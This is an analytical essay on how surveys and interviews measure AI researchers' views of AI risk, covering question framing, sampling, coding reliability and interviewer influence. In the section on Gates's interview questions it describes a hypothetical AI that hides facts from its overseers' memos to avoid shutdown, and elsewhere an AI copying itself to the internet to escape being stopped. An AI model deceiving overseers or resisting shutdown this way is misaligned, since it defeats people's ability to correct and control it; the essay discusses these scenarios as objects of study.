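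Only 3% of researchers put existential risk first, but the other 97% do not necessarily think it negligible. Only 9% put misinformation first, and most of the rest were plainly troubled by it too. The list may exaggerate concern, since it reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of, and ticking a box takes little effort. The share of researchers who take a danger seriously probably lies between the share who put it first and the share who ticked it, but for misinformation those figures are so far apart that the range is of little use.

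ESPAI's median of 5% also doesn't show that extinction is most researchers' main concern. The survey had no question about the probability of a ruined election or mass unemployment, so respondents could not say that these were more likely. Someone who gives extinction a 5% probability could consider it their greatest worry, a minor one, or not a worry at all.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked the same 272 AI experts both kinds of question in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, and chose the three that concerned them most. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

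Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, with 26.8% of the panel placing them in their top three. Nearly three quarters left them out, even though the experts who assessed that risk gave it, on average, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it was not among the five most common concerns.

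Some of this difference may come from different people answering each question, because the experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew well but chose their concerns from all 24. Saeri and colleagues' percentages also can't be compared with ESPAI's, because their threshold for a catastrophe was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

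#### The wording of an open question

Open questions have framing effects too. American pollsters have long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and by 2009 hardly anyone said the environment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave about 900 adults one of four versions of the question:

| Problem that respondents had to name | Environment or global warming | Economy or unemployment |
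|---|---|---|
| Most important for the country today | 1% | 49% |
| Most important for the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important for the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious for the world in the future if nobody acts to stop it | 25% | 10% |

The environment went from being rarely mentioned to being the most common answer, though the four groups held the same opinions apart from chance differences. A telephone survey of 1,005 people found nearly the same increase between the first and last versions, from 2% to 21%. Yeager and colleagues added the condition that nobody acts because some people might consider a problem extremely serious but expect society to solve it.

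An AI researcher could easily think that way about extinction. She may believe uncontrolled AI would be disastrous but expect her colleagues to learn to control it, and therefore worry more about fake news. The UCL question has no time frame and does not ask what would happen without preventive work. A question about the most serious long-run harm AI could do without such work might produce many more answers about existential risk. It would be no more neutral than the original, because it would direct people towards distant and preventable dangers. But giving each version to half of a sample would show how much the 3.4% depends on wording.

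ESPAI would be a good place to try this, since its respondents already give probabilities and the series continues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition. If AI Impacts added one open question asking for respondents' greatest worry, it could see what people name when they put the probability of extinction at zero, 5% or 20%.

### The dispute between the two teams

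O'Donovan and colleagues argue that probabilities hide the variety and uncertainty of researchers' views, and that ESPAI leaves no room for people who would frame the risk differently. They draw on research in the sociology of technology, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. On this view, a median of 5% makes researchers' views seem more precise to the public than they are.

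The point about variety applies better to the headlines than to the survey. A probability is one way of expressing uncertainty, and 64% of ESPAI's respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Their answers ranged from great optimism to great pessimism. The median does not show that range, but AI Impacts also published the distribution and the data.

In the UCL survey, 5.4% of answers were about the public misunderstanding AI and 5.1% were about hype. Each of these worries was more common than existential risk, but neither is among ESPAI's eleven scenarios. AI Impacts let people add a scenario of their own, but only 115 of 1,345 did so. Respondents tend to work with the options they are given, so a closed list can miss a common worry without anyone pointing it out.

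O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that their results support the idea that researchers close to AI are more uncertain about it. That doesn't follow from the variety of the researchers' answers, because one may be sure that bias is the worst problem while another is sure that job losses are. A question about probabilities might at least begin to measure how uncertain each of them is.

Grace and colleagues defend asking for probabilities by arguing that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when individual errors cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that most respondents share, such as one caused by reading too many alarming articles or too few. A better argument is that probabilities reveal differences between people who give the same answer to the open question. Two researchers who both write "misinformation" as their greatest worry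 might put the chance of extinction at one in five and one in a million, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which view is more common.

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey mostly over its sample. Apart from the lower response rate, AI Impacts said in an October 2025 FAQ that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, chose whom to survey in a way outsiders could not inspect, and excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. In its March 2026 paper, which answers part of this, the UCL team names the arXiv categories and dates and says it chose at random which authors to invite. The excluded questionnaires came from people who had not given consent, and researchers can't properly use such answers. But it is odd that 1,058 people finished a questionnaire without consenting, and the paper does not explain why.

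These criticisms do little to undermine the 3.4% figure, since respondents in a perfect sample would still have had to choose one worry each. The UCL team's objections don't show that researchers privately give extinction a much lower chance than 5%. Each team has found real weaknesses in the other's survey, but neither has shown that the other's main result is wrong. Grace's own impression is that AI researchers often worry more about outcomes other than extinction, which is consistent with the UCL result.

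### Optimism, inevitability and "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. According to Tech Brew, the 87% combines 54% who see more benefits and 33% who see a balance, while another 9% see more risks. The same breakdown means that 42% of researchers think the risks are at least as large as the benefits. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL team's first report on the survey, also found that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

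The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so the 51% who called it inevitable (24% disagreed and 25% chose neither) may have had very different systems and timescales in mind. The question is also about the future, although the team that asked it objects to treating researchers as forecasters.

Even so, people's answers about whether AGI is inevitable are related to what they worry about. Existential risk or alignment worried 5% of those who think AGI is inevitable and 1% of those who don't. The team made many comparisons, so some would look significant by chance, but this gap is about five times its standard error. Hype shows the opposite pattern, worrying 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes sense, because people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive have little reason to fear it and can reasonably be annoyed by those who promise it.

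Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only about one in twenty of these researchers named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, so the support for speed could come entirely from the others.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". They take the phrase from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. A quarter of the answers were about how people use AI, and few mentioned superintelligence or machines taking over, which supports this reading.

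A worry about misuse is weak evidence of how powerful someone expects a technology to become. Most people who fear nuclear weapons fear what governments will do with them, and they don't regard the bomb as a normal technology. Half of the UCL respondents expected AGI, which is hard to reconcile with seeing AI as a technology like electricity, although some may have meant something modest by the term. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The answers support only the narrower conclusion that in mid-2024 most researchers were more worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

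## What long interviews add

O'Donovan and colleagues often had to guess what a short written answer meant, but an interviewer can ask the person to explain. In March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented a computational neuroscientist with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The neuroscientist replies, "Oh, I completely agree," in Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022), where "cvgig" replaces the person's name.

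A survey would have recorded only that the neuroscientist agreed. In the interview, the neuroscientist gave mostly political reasons, saying that people could never settle on what such a system should aim for and that governments and companies already abuse people. But the argument is that designers who know what they want may still fail to get it. Gates then suggested that an AI might misread even one person's wishes. The neuroscientist agreed with that too, and added that researchers are nowhere near understanding how their systems work.

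### Choosing people

Gates interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release. The 86 interviews in the main study ended on 4 March, and Gates (2022) notes in *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022* that they also came before a run of new language and image models that spring. The other 11 interviews were a separate set, and Gates offered more money for them. Six of those 11 people had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, like the 86. Gates picked the other five because their opinions on safety seemed particularly useful.

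The invitation asked how active researchers see AI and the future of the field, and did not mention AI safety. In a forum comment, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to talk. If that is right, the 92 interviews with conference authors took more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to discuss their work, help out or earn the money. Choosing names at random can't prevent this bias when so few people take part. The interviewees were also young, with a median age of about 30, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students.

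Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked for people who had thought about AI that automates AI research, because few researchers in a random sample would have. They invited 182 people in 2025, and 25 (14%) agreed. Seven had written papers on the subject, and eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through personal contacts, some from the AI safety fellowship that funded the study, and through snowball sampling, in which interviewees recommend others. The team asked for names of people who might disagree, which should have made the group less uniform.

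Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues call all of them leading researchers, although five were doctoral students. Still, the study included employees of the companies that train the largest models, whom the big surveys can't separate from the rest of industry.

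For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, chosen for their range of opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easy they were to track down. All of them accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk, so the interviews can show how much people who share that belief disagree about the details, but not how common the belief is.

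### The questions

Gates usually began by asking about the greatest benefits and risks of AI, and then what the world would look like 50 or more years from now. Gates next asked whether and when AI would be able to do every current job, including a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments, each with a story about an AI that runs a company.

In the first story, the owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to translate such wishes fully into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so the AI may follow its instructions literally without doing what the owner meant. Gates then asked for an opinion on the alignment argument that the neuroscientist had accepted.

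In the second story, people must approve the AI's plans from a one-page memo. The AI notices that they shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but it can't earn a profit while it is switched off. Gates asked what interviewees thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. The argument applies instrumental convergence, which Gates called instrumental incentives.

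Both arguments combine a prediction about behaviour with a judgment that the behaviour is dangerous, and people can accept either part without the other. When Gates asked the audience at a Stanford talk about the second argument, one person typed "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." A yes-or-no question would not have let that person give both parts of the answer.

The questions also varied between interviews. Some never reached the second argument because the earlier questions took so long. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, conducted on 2 February 2022, Gates used a version of the guide that included neither argument. Gates instead asked Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor, about his motives, his worries and his colleagues' beliefs.

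Field and colleagues used 14 main questions. They first asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the interviewee expected an intelligence explosion, and what milestones would come before one. An intelligence explosion is a process in which each AI system builds a better successor, faster than the last time, until people are no longer needed. Questions about risks and rules came last. Interviewees were also asked their opinion of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. The interviewer described it to anyone who didn't know it.

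### What researchers said in 2022

According to *Interviews*, the website of Gates's project, 75% of the 97 said at some point that AI with roughly human-level general abilities would arrive eventually. Opinion was split on both arguments:

| Argument | People with a recorded response | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not do exactly what its designers intended | 95 | 55 | 58 | at least 18 |
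| AI will have an incentive to avoid being shut off | 91 | 55 | 51 | at least 15 |

Gates's team counted anyone who accepted an argument at any point in the interview as accepting it. By that rule, 58% of those who responded accepted the first argument and 60% the second. Counting only people who never rejected the argument would have lowered the shares to at most 39% and 44%, so the claim that "most researchers accepted the argument" holds only under the more generous rule. Both rules are defensible, because people think aloud in a long conversation and some change their minds.

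The most common objections to the alignment argument were these:

- researchers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI
- people have alignment problems with one another too
- developers will test systems and catch failures before releasing them
- developers will not give AI goals that cause this problem
- AI does not need to be perfectly aligned

The main objections to the shutdown argument were that developers would not design the AI's goals that way, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Most of these objections are predictions about developers rather than machines, so someone who makes them can accept that a badly designed AI would be dangerous and still expect competent people not to build one. Safety researchers and others in Field's survey had the same disagreement over control.

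Gates answered several of the objections. Most people have little power and resemble one another in biology and culture, so a conflict between people is a poor guide to a conflict with a far more capable machine. A supervisor may not notice when an AI that reasons better than she does is deceiving her. Gates was more sympathetic to the view that nobody can usefully study the failures of a technology that is several breakthroughs away. That is a good reason to wait if AGI is 300 years away, but a poor one if it is 20.

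Seventeen interviewees said misuse was a bigger problem than AI pursuing the wrong goals, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates believes the war influenced some of these comparisons.

### What researchers said in 2025

When the later interviews took place, in August and September 2025, companies were openly trying to automate AI research. Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster research would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Only six interviewees raised the concern that whoever automates research first could gain lasting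 power over everyone else.

Researchers at frontier companies could hold very different views of automated research. One called it "a superset worry relative to all the other ones." Another objected to treating it as a sudden event, saying "to me, it seems much more gradual."

Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 considered automated research a severe risk and 16 doubted for technical reasons that AI progress would become explosive, so at least 11 must have held both views. A researcher can therefore worry about automation without expecting an intelligence explosion, perhaps because research that goes only a few times faster would already be too fast for governments to keep up with. A survey limited to the probability of an explosion would miss this group.

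Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the frontier-company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

The divide is more about what will happen than about whether it would be dangerous. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated research as a severe risk, and only 16 of the 25 were non-academics, so at least four of the nine academics must have named it.

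Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. People inside companies have watched predictions of failure turn out wrong, and the academics who believe most strongly in rapid progress leave universities for companies. Companies also have a reason to sound optimistic because they need to impress investors, while academics earn respect by finding faults. The interviews can't show how much each explanation matters. Separating the effect of working at a company from the beliefs people bring with them would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they joined one.

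### What follow-up questions reveal

Interviewers can find out how people understand a term. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Participants often called this a bad definition and answered using a different one. McLean also asked about an "existential catastrophe", which most participants took to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some then talked about AI seizing control, and others about permanent damage to society.

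Such differences can change a person's estimate. Nora Belrose, one of the 17, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality caused by AI at around 5%. If ESPAI had asked her about extinction or "severe disempowerment of the human species", she might have answered about 1%, or up to 6% if she counted rule by a small elite. Readers could not have told from either number alone that she worried mostly about who controls AI.

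Interviews can also show which premise of an argument someone rejects. Alex Turner, another of McLean's participants, thought an AI takeover was possible but doubted that it would come from an AI misunderstanding its instructions, because language models usually understand what people mean from a few words. He thought an AI would take over only if a person told it to. The neuroscientist expected AI to fall short of its designers' intentions, but said that the danger of it resisting shutdown was "very dependent on the objective function", meaning the goal its designers chose. Evidence that AI systems understand instructions would support Turner's objection, but it would do much less to reassure the neuroscientist, who doubted that people could agree on what to ask for.

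In the 2025 interviews, a professor said he saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, which he described largely as a vast search through technical settings. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be. They disagreed more about what research consists of than about what machines can do. Fifteen participants drew some distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

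Interviewers can sometimes also tell whether an opinion existed before they asked for it. The neuroscientist said that general AI was too far off to put a date on, then gave an estimate of more than 50 years. When Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, the neuroscientist answered, "I don't know." In a web survey, the same person would probably have typed a number, and it would have looked as firm as anyone else's. Duvenaud, by contrast, estimated that he had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and the distant future. He feared that people could lose control of machines or become unable to remove their governments, and he already had reasons for both fears.

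Gates wrote in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, so many of them were probably judging the argument for the first time. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. The team checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that people were revising a view they had just expressed.

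This makes it harder to say what the interviews measured. When someone forms an opinion during a conversation, the transcript records a reaction to one interviewer's version of an argument rather than a belief the person already held. These reactions are still useful for learning how researchers respond to the case for AI risk. About half of those whom Gates contacted months later said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

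### From recording to category

After an interview, software or an assistant transcribes the recording, and the team removes names and other identifying details. Researchers then code the transcript by attaching a label to each passage that expresses a certain idea, such as "developers will test it first". They can write the labels in advance or, as all three teams largely did, develop them from what people said. Finally, they count the labels, which is the easiest step.

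As with the UCL survey's written answers, the usual check is to have a second person code independently. Some of the agreement between the two coders will be luck, which a common measure called Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When a large majority of participants fall into the same category, coders can agree often without being reliable. Kappa accounts for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If two coders agreed on 80% of the answers to Gates's alignment question, and each marked 58% of them as accepting the argument, they would agree on about 51% by chance (0.58² + 0.42²), and kappa would be about 0.59. If they also agreed on 80% of Field and colleagues' interviews, but each decided that 80% of the participants see automated research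 as a severe risk, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only about 0.38.

None of the three studies reports such a figure. One person who had not conducted Gates's interviews did most of the coding, and Gates made occasional corrections without checking everything. The team calls the process "somewhat haphazard". McLean includes a chart of how many major breakthroughs participants thought human-level AI would need, and says that some of the estimates came from asking them and others from "the vibe of the conversation".

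Gates's project also includes an accidental test of how much coding matters. The team classified each person's research area twice, once from the interview and once from their web pages. The share of deep learning researchers who did not accept the alignment argument was 55% using the interview classification and 35% using the web page classification. The results differed this much even though research area should be much easier to code than an opinion about the future.

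In the 2025 study, Field and colleagues say they did not calculate agreement between coders because Field developed the themes alone. For some of the counts, they gave Claude one transcript at a time and had it choose a category and list supporting quotations. This made the procedure consistent and easy to repeat. But in their published example instructions, they also told Claude what kind of organisation the person worked for. A coder who knows that a speaker is an academic may read an ambiguous remark as sceptical, which could exaggerate the divide the study reports. Removing that line and running the transcripts again would be an easy way to check.

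Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, Field and colleagues say that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for themselves. In the results, they say that half (ten) of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this. The abstract also lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, although it came up in only six interviews. Field and colleagues may have used a broader definition in the abstract, but they don't give one. The figure of 20 out of 25 comes from the same kind of judgment, and they don't explain what a person had to say to be counted.

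Outsiders could recode much of Gates's material, because 83 of the 97 researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Field and colleagues promised participants that they would delete their interview transcripts once the research was complete. That may have encouraged company employees to speak freely, but nobody will be able to check the coding after the transcripts are deleted.

### Why the counts are not shares of the field

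Twenty out of 25 is 80%, and it is tempting to report that 80% of leading AI researchers fear automated research. Even in a random sample, 25 people would be too few to support such a precise figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 25, the range is about 61% to 91%.

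Even that range does not apply, because the formula assumes a random sample. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about automated research, attended workshops on related subjects or belonged to a network of safety researchers. Such people have more reason than most to consider the subject important. The interviewer also asked how the risk compared with others only after a long discussion of the subject, when it must have been fresh in everyone's mind. In the UCL survey, which did not suggest a topic, only about one in ten people named existential risk, uncontrolled AI or something similar as their greatest worry.

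Comparisons within the sample are weaker still. Suppose six of the seven frontier-company researchers held some view and only four of the nine academics did. If the two groups were random samples from populations with identical opinions, and ten of the 16 people held the view, chance would produce a split at least as unlikely as this one about one time in seven. The evidence for a real divide between companies and universities comes more from what people said about their workplaces than from the numbers.

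Gates's larger sample began with a random selection of authors, so the range is somewhat meaningful there. In that sample, 55 out of 95 people (58%) accepted the alignment argument, with a range of 48% to 67%. The range accounts only for chance, not for the many refusals or for the effect of counting people who both accepted and rejected an argument.

Interview results can also mislead because interviewers don't ask everyone every question. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would consider working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. Thirteen people expressed some interest, which is 24% of the 55 with a recorded answer but 13% of all 97. The true share could well lie between the two, since most of those not asked were unlikely to be interested.

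McLean sensibly advises reading such counts as minimums. Seven of the 17 safety specialists found the story of a takeover by misaligned AI at least partly convincing, which means that at least seven held this view and thought it worth mentioning. Only two of the other ten explicitly disagreed, and the subject may not have come up in that form with the rest.

Interviews are better for finding the range of opinions than for measuring how common each one is. Researchers often continue until new interviews stop adding themes, a point called saturation. If a share *p* of a population would raise an idea, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen people raises it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 25 interviews, there is a 7% chance of missing an idea that one researcher in ten would raise, and a 47% chance of missing one that 3% would raise. With 97 interviews, the chance of missing the rarer idea falls to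 about 5%.

Field and colleagues do not report whether their last interviews still produced new themes. Even if they did not, the interviews could have covered only the views of the kind of people recruited. In McLean's study, for example, many participants criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organisation, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview, so its side of the argument is mostly missing.

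Interviews can identify objections, and a survey can then measure how many people share them, as Field's survey did with the main objections from Gates's transcripts.

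## How the person asking and the audience shape answers

A researcher may describe the same fear differently to a safety campaigner, to a reporter, to her manager and on an anonymous web form. An interviewer's arguments may change her mind, or she may just lean towards the answer she thinks the interviewer would like. She may take the sponsor's name on an invitation as a hint about the survey's purpose. She may also worry about what will happen if her employer or colleagues learn what she said.

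Arguments can change what a researcher believes, so her answer may be sincere but a poor guide to what she thought before she heard them. Politeness, sponsors and fear of consequences mostly change what she is willing to say.

### Effects that survey researchers have measured

People sometimes give very different answers to different interviewers. In a 1968 survey of black residents of Detroit, 35% of those interviewed by a white person said they could trust most white people, compared with 7% of those interviewed by a black person (Schuman and Converse, 1971, *The Effects of Black and White Interviewers on Black Responses in 1968*). Some people were probably being polite or careful, but the figures don't show which interviewers got more honest answers.

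For *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions from a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website, then checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates reported embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, most accurately on the website and least accurately to the interviewer, with the automated system in between.

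Because ESPAI and the UCL survey were online, politeness should affect their answers less than those in the interviews by Gates and by Field and colleagues. It is harder to say whether politeness leads people to overstate or understate their concern. Respondents will agree that AI is dangerous if they want to please a worried interviewer, but may play the danger down if they want to impress sceptical colleagues.

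In June 2022, Gates asked the audience of a talk at Stanford the interview questions, and they typed their answers into a chat. They had just heard a 23-minute introduction that included the case for existential risk. None of the replies that Gates read out rejected the argument that AI will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, whereas more than half of the interviewees who responded to it had rejected it at some point. A chat that the speaker reads aloud is a poor way to find out what sceptics think, but the setting needn't explain the whole gap, because people who attend a talk about AI risk may already be unusually sympathetic.

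### Before and after the arguments

Gates's interviews include both opinions that people already held and reactions to what Gates told them. Readers can tell the two apart by the order of the questions.

| Question | What the interviewee had heard from Gates | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefits and risks of AI | An invitation that did not mention risk | Prior opinion |
| The world in 50 or more years | The same | Prior opinion, if there was one |
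| When AI could do every job | A description of such AI, and sometimes a reply to "never" | Prior opinion at first, possibly a reaction later |
| The alignment argument | The case for it | Reaction |
| The shutdown argument | The case for both arguments, and discussion | Reaction |
| Interest in working on alignment | Most of the conversation | Reaction |

Gates also asked whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. If they remembered correctly and answered honestly, their answers reflect what they knew before the interview, no matter when Gates asked.

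When Gates opened by asking about risks, interviewees named concerns similar to those in the UCL survey, including bias, privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses and misuse by companies and countries. More than half accepted the alignment argument at some point later in the same interviews. An article based on the opening answers would be quite different from one based on this later agreement, and only the first would describe what the researchers already thought.

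Gates mostly challenged people who disagreed. If they said humans could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates suggested it might copy itself to the internet first. If they proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down, Gates replied that it would probably work this out by observing the world. Gates told people who thought human-level AI was impossible that evolution had produced human intelligence.

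The team counted anyone who accepted an argument at any point, so some of the people who both accepted and rejected the alignment argument may have accepted it only after Gates replied. Anyone could check this by noting what each person said first in the transcripts that interviewees agreed to share.

### What the follow-up measured

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 people interviewed and asked two yes-or-no questions. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* gives them as "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" Eighty-two people replied, some after reminders. About 51% said yes to the first question and 15% to the second.

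Nonresponse makes little difference here. If all 82 answered the first question, about 42 said yes. The share would be 43% if the other 15 interviewees had all said no, and 59% if they had all said yes.

The first question has bigger problems. It did not specify the direction of the change, so someone who came away convinced that the arguments were weak could truthfully answer yes. People also had to guess what they would have believed without the interview. Companies released a series of impressive AI models in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, and a researcher who began to take AI more seriously that spring might have credited her February interview instead. People were also giving their answers to Gates, with whom they had spent up to an hour in friendly discussion.

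Gates found that people's views on the two arguments did not predict whether they reported a lasting effect. If "yes" usually meant "you convinced me", those who had accepted the arguments should have said yes more often. Many may have meant something milder, for example that they now knew the subject existed.

People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates takes this as a sign that the interview answers are meaningful. They may be, but agreeable people would also tend to say yes both times. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 (41%) said they had changed their minds. That is too high an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

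It is harder to say yes out of politeness to the question about new actions, since it prompts people to think of an example. Gates found it strange that nobody who reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This doesn't show that the interest was only politeness, because just 13 people had expressed any. Even if interest and action were unrelated, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that none of the 13 took a new action.

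#### The missing comparison group

Gates wanted to learn how researchers respond to the arguments, and so presented them to the people in the sample rather than withholding them from a random half as a comparison group. People who were not interviewed also could not have answered the follow-up question, which asked whether the interview had affected them.

To measure the effect, Gates would have had to ask about the beliefs themselves, before the conversation and again months later, and have a different conversation with a randomly chosen group, perhaps about their research. Then:

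effect = (average change among those who heard the arguments) − (average change among those who did not)

If the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose by ten percentage points in the first group and by seven in the second, the arguments would explain only three points of the first group's rise, and the news or something else would explain the other seven.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a Harvard audience the same question before and after an event on AI risk. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counter-arguments, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both anonymous polls put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment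 at 50.5% on average beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

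These were members of the public who chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their estimates are not evidence of what AI researchers think. But the pattern is relevant to Gates's interviews, because about six in ten interviewees had never heard of AI alignment. If researchers react like this audience, their unfamiliarity would have made their views easier to change. The decrease among the self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be due to chance.

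Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group. The polls were only about an hour apart, so outside news can't explain much of the change, but they acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after such a talk. They argue that people really changed their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But an hour among people who seem to agree can increase confidence too. They did not poll people again months later, so nobody knows whether the six-point increase lasted.

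### Asking people who have no view

Gates described the interviews as an exploration of how experts respond to arguments about AI risk, but openly cared about the outcome. In the Stanford talk, Gates expressed personal worry about existential risk and hoped that more researchers would work on alignment. Gates later looked in the results for signs of which researchers would be receptive, and planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning and focus less on computer vision. Survey interviewers normally try not to reveal their opinions, but an interviewer who hopes to recruit has a reason to make the arguments as persuasive as possible.

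The best defence of this approach is that interviewees often had no existing opinion for it to distort. Gates said that very few interviewees knew the details of the arguments. If an interviewer asks such people about instrumental incentives without explaining the term, they will either not understand the question or guess.

An interviewer can explain a subject without taking a side. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which a random sample answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the subject and answers again. Gates's interviewees heard a prepared case for concern and had to come up with the objections themselves. Some might have found better objections in a sceptic's briefing.

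### The sponsor's name

ESPAI had no interviewer, but its invitations named the people and organisations behind it. In 2022, Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations from Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, as well as using none. A researcher who knew the two institutes might have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction.

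Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, and were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace reads these differences as noise, though they could mean the institute's name put people off. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she warns that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to raise the response rate, so she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, sent out tiny batches, and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be doing well. She thinks she would have noticed if the logo of AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had encouraged many more people to respond.

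Small batches of invitations can reveal only large differences in response rates. To reliably distinguish 8% from 9%, Grace would have needed about 12,000 invitations for each version.

Comparing response rates is also the wrong way to check for bias. Suppose a plain invitation to 1,000 researchers brings in 40 who are worried about AI and 40 who are not. Adding a safety organisation's logo might attract 15 more worried people and put off 15 of the others. The response rate would still be 8%, but the worried share would rise from 50% to 69%. AI Impacts could look for this shift by comparing the answers people gave under each logo, although it would need several hundred answers per version to detect even a ten-point difference.

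There is little evidence that many respondents recognise the people behind ESPAI. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Others may have recognised her without saying so.

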